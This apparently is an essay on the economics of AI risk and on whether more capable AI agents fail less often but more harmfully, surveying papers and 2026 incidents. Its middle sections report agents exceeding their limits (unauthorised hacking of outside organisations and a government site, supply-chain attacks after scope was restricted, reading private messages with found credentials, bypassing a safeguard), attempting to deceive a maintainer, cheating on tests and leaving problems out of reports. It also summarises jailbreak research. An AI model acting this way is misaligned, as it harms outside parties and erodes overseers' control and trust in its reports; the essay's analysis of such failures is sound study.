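In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, he finds that strongly risk-averse people should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction.

Infinite wealth can have a limited value because, if γ is above 1, extra consumption loses its value so quickly that welfare approaches a ceiling. Suppose people value a year of life at m times their yearly consumption. With the measure of welfare that Aschenbrenner and Trammell use, their present welfare is then a share m(γ − 1)/(1 + m(γ − 1)) of the ceiling. A one-off gamble that brings either infinite wealth or extinction is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below

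p = 1 / (1 + m(γ − 1))

When m is 4, the highest risk that any gain in consumption could justify is 33% if γ is 1.5, 20% if γ is 2 and 11% if γ is 3. If γ is 1, welfare has no ceiling, so enough wealth could justify almost any risk. Smaller gains justify less risk. For example, when m is 4 and γ is 2, doubling consumption would justify a risk of up to 11%.

Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Someone who cared only about the length of their own life would accept up to a 50% chance of death for twice as many years. But anyone who also counts future generations should accept a much smaller risk, because extinction would prevent those lives. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec (2025) likewise calls for stronger safeguards to balance the economic benefits of advanced AI against irreversible harm.

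In Jones's models, by contrast, the speed at which a society reaches a given level of technology makes no difference to cumulative risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell explain that he in effect sets ζ at 1, so each advance carries the same danger however quickly it comes. If γ is above 1, the planner should still stop at some level of technology. Stopping ends all danger in his models, but in a world with existing dangers, a society that stops developing AI also gives up any help AI might have provided against them.

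### Whether the dangerous period will end

People who hope faster progress will bring safety usually think humanity is in a *time of perils*, a temporary period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this. Carl Sagan popularised this view, but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass.

In an online comment, Thorstad points out that the hypothesis requires existential risk to stay moderate for a long time, rise, then fall to almost nothing and remain there forever. Few quantities in nature behave this way, so he would give the hypothesis a probability below one in a million unless there were a specific reason to expect this pattern.

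That figure applies only if there is no such reason, and the growth models are meant to provide one. But Thorstad is right that a modest fall in hazard would not be enough. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a society needs an average hazard below about 1 in 1.4 million a year, which is roughly 1,400 times lower than the 0.1% in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's simulation.

According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. He objects that the 2020 version linked danger to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. A rich society can easily give up some consumption, but that does not make a dangerous pathogen harder to create.

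Aschenbrenner and Trammell reply that their 2024 model is robust to this objection. The model does let technology raise the hazard directly, but it also assumes that a large enough sacrifice can make any technology as safe as people want. That assumption is plausible for a technology that needs large factories, which a government can close, but much less plausible for weapons as easy to make as those in Bostrom's imagined world.

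The disagreement affects the value of preventing a catastrophe now. Suppose the risk is 20% every century, forever. Humanity would then survive another four full centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add only one more. If the risk will instead soon become negligible, surviving this century could give humanity millions of years.

### Without a planner

Nobody sets safety policy for the whole world. A country that restricts a dangerous technology bears the full burden of doing so, but other countries receive most of the benefit.

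The simulation's formulas give a rough idea of how much this could matter for ten equal countries that each produce a tenth of the hazard and consider only their own losses. Each country ignores nine-tenths of the benefit of its own precautions, so they all start later and do too little. The hazard then peaks more than 60 years later than it would under a single planner, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 falls from 65% to less than 15%. In this example, cooperation raises the chance of survival far more than the ten-year leap in technology does.

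Wealth may not help if countries fear one another. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant argued that fear of conquest can lead people to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Nuclear weapons partly support this objection. The United States had one of the highest average incomes in the world when it built tens of thousands of warheads, mainly because of the Soviet Union.

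Firms can face similar pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. When the potential market is small, firms race only if they expect to benefit, but above a critical size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Such a firm may have no reason to stop alone if its rivals would continue.

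In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of disaster once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. A policy that makes one race safer could therefore make another more dangerous.

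### Speeding up protection first

Governments and funders can speed up some kinds of research while slowing down others. In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technology development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would.

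Suppose researchers will develop a dangerous technique in 10 years and an effective defence against it in 20, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1% in each year between.

| Research that doubles in speed | Dangerous technique arrives | Defence arrives | Risk before the defence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 9.6% |
| All | Year 5 | Year 10 | 4.9% |
| Only the dangerous research | Year 5 | Year 20 | 14% |
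| Only the defensive research | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0% |

Speeding up everything halves the gap, which is Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument in miniature. Speeding up only the defence removes the gap.

Research is often hard to divide this neatly. Scientists may need to study a dangerous pathogen to make a vaccine against it, and asteroid defences and better missile-tracking sensors could also help an attacker. General protections, such as cleaner indoor air, avoid some of these problems.

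Slowing down dangerous research is harder than funding a defence, because every country capable of doing the research has to cooperate, while a defence can be funded by one willing government or donor. But inventing a defence early will not be enough if it is expensive to use or works only when most people adopt it.

AI companies are now debating how far to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking international cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its AI agents had probed US government websites,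 according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Such a slowdown targets one technology, so the argument against slowing all progress applies to it only in part. If other dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, a two-year delay adds about 0.2 points. If advanced AI carries a one-off risk of 10%, the delay lowers total risk as long as it reduces the AI risk to below 9.8%. But developers who refuse to slow down could take the lead during those two years, and if they are less careful, the risk could rise.

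## Whether a more capable AI system fails less often but does more harm

The case for slowing AI development depends partly on how AI systems fail as they become more capable. One hypothesis is that a more capable system makes fewer errors on the kinds of tasks its developers trained and tested it on, but that the worst of its remaining errors do more harm.

There are two reasons to expect a more capable system to do more harm when it fails. It can do more with the same access to computers or money. People who rarely see it fail may also give it more access and check its work less, much as a levee encourages people to build on a flood plain.

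### Failure rate times harm

If a system fails on a task with probability q, and a failure does harm L on average, the expected harm from each task is

H = q × L

If greater capability cuts q to a tenth, expected harm falls only if L grows less than tenfold. The table uses invented numbers.

| System | Chance of failure | Average harm per failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 1 in 100 | $100 | $1 |
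| Newer system with limited access | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.50 |
| Newer system with wide access | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 |

Total harm also depends on how much people use the system. If they give the newer system ten times as many tasks as the older one, total harm rises fivefold even with limited access, because the average harm per task falls only by half.

A few very costly failures can outweigh all the others. Suppose the newer system fails on one in every 1,000 tasks, and one in every 1,000 of those failures costs $10 million. The $10 million failures then add $10 to the expected harm of each task. But someone who tested the system on 10,000 tasks would see about ten failures, and would have a 99% chance of seeing none that cost $10 million.

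### Reliability on ordinary tasks and longer ones

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser. They compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, where reliability covers consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well a model's confidence predicts its success.

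The measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Low consistency therefore means that people who have seen an agent do a task once cannot count on it to do the task again, not that newer models fail more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

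Rabanser and colleagues also used an AI model to judge how often AI customer service agents broke rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. This supports the claim that more capable systems fail less often. It is only weak evidence about the worst harm they could do, because the severity scale stops at 1 and a customer service agent can do only limited damage.

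Longer tasks can cancel out a gain in reliability. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%. But if people then give the agent 1,000-step tasks, the chance falls back to 37%.

### Systematic and random errors

The harm from a failure may depend on whether the system was pursuing the wrong goal or behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting error into two parts:

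error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its mean squared error is also 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

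Models from 2025 attempted science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When a model answered the same question many times, its longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

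In a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. A model's random errors can fall while its incoherence rises, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. For example, if total error falls from 20 to 8 and that share rises from 50% to 75%, random error falls from 10 to 6 and systematic error falls from 10 to 2.

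Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures would be harder to predict but easier to reduce by averaging many answers, which lowered variance in their tests. However, averaging cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

Their conclusion depends on training having rewarded the right thing, which they believe it did in their tasks. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias will dominate as models become more capable. There is some evidence of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. A model that cheats may be pursuing a high score very coherently.

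### Whether larger models resist attack better

People also cause failures on purpose. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules, and larger models do not reliably resist jailbreaks better than smaller ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks on seven models tended to succeed less often against the larger ones, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). For example, 62% of attacks succeeded against one model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 31% against one with 3 billion.

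Greater capability can make some attacks easier. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no overall link between size and resistance, but larger models were more vulnerable to two attacks that use meaningful language, probably because they understood the harmful instructions better. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted misleading text that looked like a model's own reasoning, and the smallest model in each family resisted it best.

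Safety training seems to matter more than size to jailbreak resistance. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), one automated attack succeeded 33% of the time against a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55% against one with 32 billion. Resistance declined less in OpenAI's GPT models, which the paper attributes to stronger safety training.

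Developers have since made their strongest models much harder to attack. The time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a general jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

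OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, reports that resistance to attacks hidden in web pages and other outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them now has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%. OpenAI achieved this partly by using another AI system to attack its models and then training them to resist, so capable AI can also help repair weaknesses.

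This progress can reverse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that two later models were initially worse at resisting jailbreaks, which led the company to adjust how the models handle high-risk requests.

### What AI agents have done outside their instructions

The damage an AI agent could do by hacking has grown quickly. AISI built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

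The test made the attack easier because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result shows how much a stronger model can do in favourable conditions, but it doesn't show how often one would attack a real company.

Agents have also attacked real organisations without permission. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics site and read non-public files.

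ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* links to a report that traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty configurations at the same testing company, Irregular. Several systems can therefore fail together because their developers share a supplier. (OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but that attack involved hundreds of agents working together.)

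UK AISI had its own incident that month, when agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of 122 hacking test runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm, and it is unclear whether the model knew it was dealing with real people. OpenAI notes that the agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it.

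None of these events came close to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. They show that agents can cause harm outside a test, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because most of the events happened while people were asking agents to hack something.

### Why a few models do not make a trend

In September 2026 AISI published a more controlled comparison. AISI placed OpenAI models in a simulation, switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and recorded how often the models attacked software suppliers outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

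The rate rises with each model, but three models are too few to establish a trend. If capability had no effect and the order of the three rates were random, they would still rise with each model one time in six. The models also come from one company and differ in training as well as capability, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of capability.

A completed attack requires both the willingness to attack and the skill to succeed. GPT-5.5 may therefore have completed none partly because it lacked the skill. The test conditions may also have affected the models differently. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The two older models never asked. AISI warns that a model may also behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation.

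These figures measure how often serious failures happened, not how much harm they would have done. If the trend were real, it would conflict with the simple claim that more capable systems fail less often, but it would fit the narrower claim about familiar tasks.

The test also shows that incoherent failures can be dangerous, because a system that behaves inconsistently from one run to the next can still pursue a harmful plan competently within a run. If a run with an attack is scored 1 and a run without one is scored 0, and the error is split into bias and variance, variance accounts for 71% of Astra's error. Yet each completed attack was a long, organised sequence of actions.

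### Evidence that severe failures are becoming rarer

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra seriously misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company compared the two models in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's cases included reading private messages with a login credential it had found, and changing a script to get round a safeguard. If the cases are independent, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

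Serious failures became about half as common on these tasks, so the expected harm from them fell unless each one did more than twice as much damage. OpenAI defined a serious failure by how strongly a reasonable user would object, rather than by how much damage it did, so its result doesn't show whether the damage per failure rose that much. The result is still evidence against the idea that stronger models inevitably misbehave more in everyday work.

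The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra improved most on tests that resembled known incidents. Misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to 0% on one such test but only two- to threefold in realistic work, and minor failures were about as common as before. The post concludes that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing their cause, and that nothing else easily explains the pattern. That conclusion is too strong, because realistic tasks contain more ambiguous situations, so they would be harder to improve on in any case. But the pattern is a good reason not to assume that Astra will behave well in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI also says that an absence of failures in its tests does not prove reliability elsewhere.

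Both results could be right, because OpenAI mostly simulated ordinary programming, while AISI tested hacking with safeguards off. A model that behaves better on ordinary programming tasks but worse in a hacking test would fit the hypothesis well.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would undermine safety research while working as programming assistants, and found no confirmed sabotage. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are much weaker than Astra, so this result may not apply to Astra either.

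OpenAI's later models show that progress is not automatic. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less likely to give up on difficult tasks but worse at staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authority, since an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also try things nobody authorised.

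OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its failure rates stayed about the same on most tests of unwanted behaviour, but it was more likely to leave known problems out of its reports.

### Whether safety measures could increase the harm

If stronger systems do more harm when they fail, delaying a failure could make it worse. In *AI Safety* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. A friend who gives her chalk to improve her grip only lets her fall from higher up. Their argument has four premises:

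1. An AI failure that kills at least 10,000 people is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety.

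The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the death toll from a failure grows by 10,000 every year. A safety measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from 10% to 5%. The table shows the expected deaths from the first failure.

| When the danger ends | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 30,000 | 20,000 |
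| After 25 years | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Never | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the measure doubles the expected deaths if the danger never ends. If the danger ends within about 25 years, the measure saves lives, because it raises the chance that no failure happens.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to end the danger. The people who write and enforce safeguards make mistakes. Causing damage doesn't require the precise control that near-perfect safety does. Even if protection kept pace with danger, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but not to be certain that one will kill 10,000 people.

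Another objection is that later failures matter too. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack is larger, but we still save 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI catastrophe is less certain than the terrorist's plan, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. This reply is in tension with their first premise, although the catastrophe they mean here is the end of humanity.

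They are right that people learn from early failures, but people can learn from failures far smaller than the ones in the argument. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody. Safety measures make this learning easier if they record and investigate small failures, but measures that only hide such failures would support the third premise.

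OpenAI's decisions also show that the third premise is true of some safety measures and false of others. The company's own rules required strong safeguards even for internal use of Astra, so the safeguards helped put a more powerful system into use. But its safety tests stopped it from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to the public.

Cappelen and colleagues are also sceptical of measures that limit the damage, because harm is difficult to undo and delaying a failure can make the eventual failure worse. But they accept that handles fixed to the cliff could help the climber by giving her something to grab as she fell. Cutting off a test environment from the internet similarly limits what an agent can reach if it ignores its instructions. A correct configuration would have kept Claude out of the three organisations' systems however capable the model was.

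## Whether groups of more capable AI agents cooperate or collapse

Companies increasingly run many AI agents that share code, computing power and markets, and a group can fail even when each member does its own job well. Researchers can't rerun human history with more or less intelligent people, but they can give a group of AI agents a task, replace its members with more capable models and see what changes. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, and few studies have managed that.

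Skilled agents do not automatically make a good team. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a Google DeepMind preprint suggesting that a team of agents often does worse than one agent working alone. Tests of single models may also miss dangers that arise only in groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety researchers mostly try to align individual models with human values, although agents in a group also influence one another.

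### Seven small models and one scarce resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven AI agents competing for a limited resource, like electric cars sharing C charging points. Each agent ran a small language model with 124 to 410 million parameters and repeatedly decided whether to try to use the resource. If more than C agents tried at once, the system overloaded. An agent gained a point if it tried and there was room, or if it held back and the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point.

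The agents do not know C and cannot talk to each other. Each model receives a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicts the next number. The program that runs the game does know C, and it adds up the probabilities the model gives to every number from 0 to C. The total, P, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. The agent then tries with probability

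q = pP + (1 − p)(1 − P)

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's prediction, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. If P is 0.8, the follower tries 80% of the time and its opposite tries 20% of the time. An agent with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever its model predicts.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | How the agents decide |
|---|---|
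| 1 | Each flips a coin weighted so that C agents try on average |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that change as the agents learn from results |
| 3 | Different models, all with p = 1 |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that change |
| 5 | The same as level 4, but agents also form groups with others of similar disposition |

When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When there was more room, levels 4 and 5 did best. The ranking changed near C/N = 0.5, where N is the number of agents, and Johnson found the same change with 11 and 15 agents.

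His explanation is that agents that act alike cause large swings in demand. He measures this by squaring the size of each group that moves together and adding the squares. If all seven agents do the same thing, the total is 7² = 49. At level 5 the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent acting alone, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. With two places available, forming groups cut the overload rate by about 12 percentage points compared with level 4, but with plenty of room it made overloads slightly more common.

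With only one charging place, the level 5 system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their models' predictions won 84.2% of the time. Johnson presents this as individuals profiting while the group fails. But an agent also wins if it holds back during an overload, so most of these wins probably went to agents that did not charge.

### Why the simplest agents did so well

The five levels add variety, learning and awareness of other agents, but none makes a model larger. They therefore test the sophistication of a population, not the intelligence of its members. Johnson labels level 1, the simplest population, "identical LLMs", but his methods describe coin flips with a probability of C/N. Setting that probability requires knowing both the capacity (C) and the number of agents (N), which gives level 1 an advantage the other levels lack.

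Two groups of agents that act at random, with no intelligence, can produce a crossover. In one group of seven, each agent tries with probability C/7, where C is the capacity. In the other, each agent tries with probability 1/2 regardless of capacity.

| Places available (C) | Overload rate, coins weighted to match capacity | Overload rate, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
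| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The agents that flip fair coins do worse with three places or fewer and better with four or more, the same crossover Johnson found. They rarely overload a large system because on average only half of them try for a place, which leaves some places empty. Demand at Johnson's level 5 also stayed around three or four agents as capacity grew. Much of the contrast between simple and sophisticated agents may therefore come from how well each population's demand matches capacity.

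The comparison between levels 4 and 5 does not have this problem, because neither group knows the capacity and Johnson used the same random seeds for both. He suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap software in every car, but that would work only if someone programmed the right ratio into the software and updated it whenever a station broke down or an eighth car arrived.

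### Whether larger models overload the system more

Johnson cites an earlier study in which larger models did worse than smaller ones, to show that the problem is not limited to small models. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran the same kind of game with commercial models from three developers and told the agents both N and C. With four agents and two places, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by independent coin flips would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

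The pairs include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belong to the same generation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which were released more than a year apart. Mori and Johnson report only pooled figures for the size comparison, so readers cannot tell whether each larger model did worse than the smaller one in its pair. They also give no margins of error, and they acknowledge that the runs differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in the amount of added randomness.

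Those personalities could easily matter more than size. In runs with three larger models and one place, agents with a cautious personality overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, and agents with an optimistic one in 89%. That 64-point difference came from a sentence or two of instructions, and it was larger than the 19-point difference from size.

Another result in the study is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent must have contributed to one in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of 20 agents from their four-player runs with large models in a category whose 42 members contributed to overloads in only 21% of rounds on average. That average is too low to fit the 72.5%, even if the other 23 members never contributed to an overload. Both figures can be right only if they describe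 different runs.

The claim that larger models coordinate worse therefore has little support from this study, but the danger it describes is real. If N agents each try with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of total demand is

Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Suppose 100 agents share a system with room for 60, and each tries to use it half the time. If they act independently, demand exceeds capacity in about 2% of rounds. A correlation of only 0.1 between their choices leaves average demand at 50 but makes the variance almost 11 times as large, so demand exceeds capacity in roughly 26% of rounds.

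Agents built on the same model can be much more alike than this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In another test, agents that had no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

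This is *correlated failure*, the same weakness that makes copies of a program fail together. Anthropic expects less of it outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and developers, but still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would. More capable models might not reduce the danger, because a more reliable agent may repeat the same choice more consistently.

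### Reasoning models and free-riding

An overload happens when agents fail to take turns. A *social dilemma*, such as the prisoner's dilemma, is harder to solve because each agent gains by acting selfishly. In the human experiments on repeated games, people with higher test scores were better at resisting a small immediate gain. Some AI models with stronger reasoning were worse at resisting it.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played a 15-round game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent that contributes a token gets back about 0.23, while the other six together gain about 1.37. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

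Some of the models came from the same family, which allows a closer comparison. In the table, contributions of five tokens or fewer count as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
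| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The four models without special training in reasoning never free-rode. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people gave in a similar experiment. The explanations o1-mini produced for its choices often included the point that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

Within the reasoning families, however, greater capability did not consistently make models more selfish. The larger o1-preview free-rode less than o1-mini. As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, its average contribution rose, while its free-riding fell and then rose. The o1-preview and o3-mini-high results each come from a single run because of the cost. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else about how the company trained them could explain the difference. The study shows that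 a model can reason well but cooperate poorly, not that the reasoning caused the selfishness.

An earlier simulation, GovSim (2024), suggested instead that more capable agents cooperate better. Its agents share a natural resource, such as a fishery, and must limit what they take. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently used up the resource despite good intentions.

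### Governing a fishery that cannot feed everyone

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), a successor to GovSim, compares the same models with and without extended reasoning. Five agents run a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each catch double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round, or 35 in total. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 a round indefinitely. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56, so they can eventually take only 28 a round, enough for four agents.

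The agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four developers and counted a group as successful if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. When fish were plentiful, letting agents make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, though the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, only 2.5% of the groups with laws succeeded.

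Extended reasoning raised that figure to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 groups. This is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than the public goods game, because the models were otherwise the same, and here reasoning helped. But all 11 groups succeeded by reducing their membership, and Rehm's measure counts starvation as a failure but not expulsion.

Replacing extended reasoning with a treasury reserve of 100 units produced the same success rate. Fewer agents lost their place, and ten of those 11 groups kept all five members.

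The wording of a decision also had a large effect. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on one law that would expel a member. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot showed who would go immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would come later. Two-thirds of all voters' explanations of the delayed version mentioned the expulsion, so most voters who approved it were not confused. In another test, 91% of agents accepted their own removal when food was scarcest if they were given a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% if the sentence was about self-interest. Since one sentence can change behaviour this much, a small difference between two models in a single set-up is weak evidence of how capability affects cooperation.

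### Larger groups and stronger incentives to be selfish

Most of these groups are far smaller than those that might share a real market or network. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided the cost of running hundreds of models by asking each model to write complete strategies in advance. They told the model to put the group first in some cases and its own user first in others. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of anyone who earned more.

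| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing enough to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

Here 0% is the worst possible result for the group and 100% is the best. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games.

In the public goods game, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. A player who contributes one unit gets back 2/n, where n is the size of the group. That is half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the player loses almost the whole contribution. When groups are small, a few will consist entirely of cooperators, who can earn enough for others to copy them.

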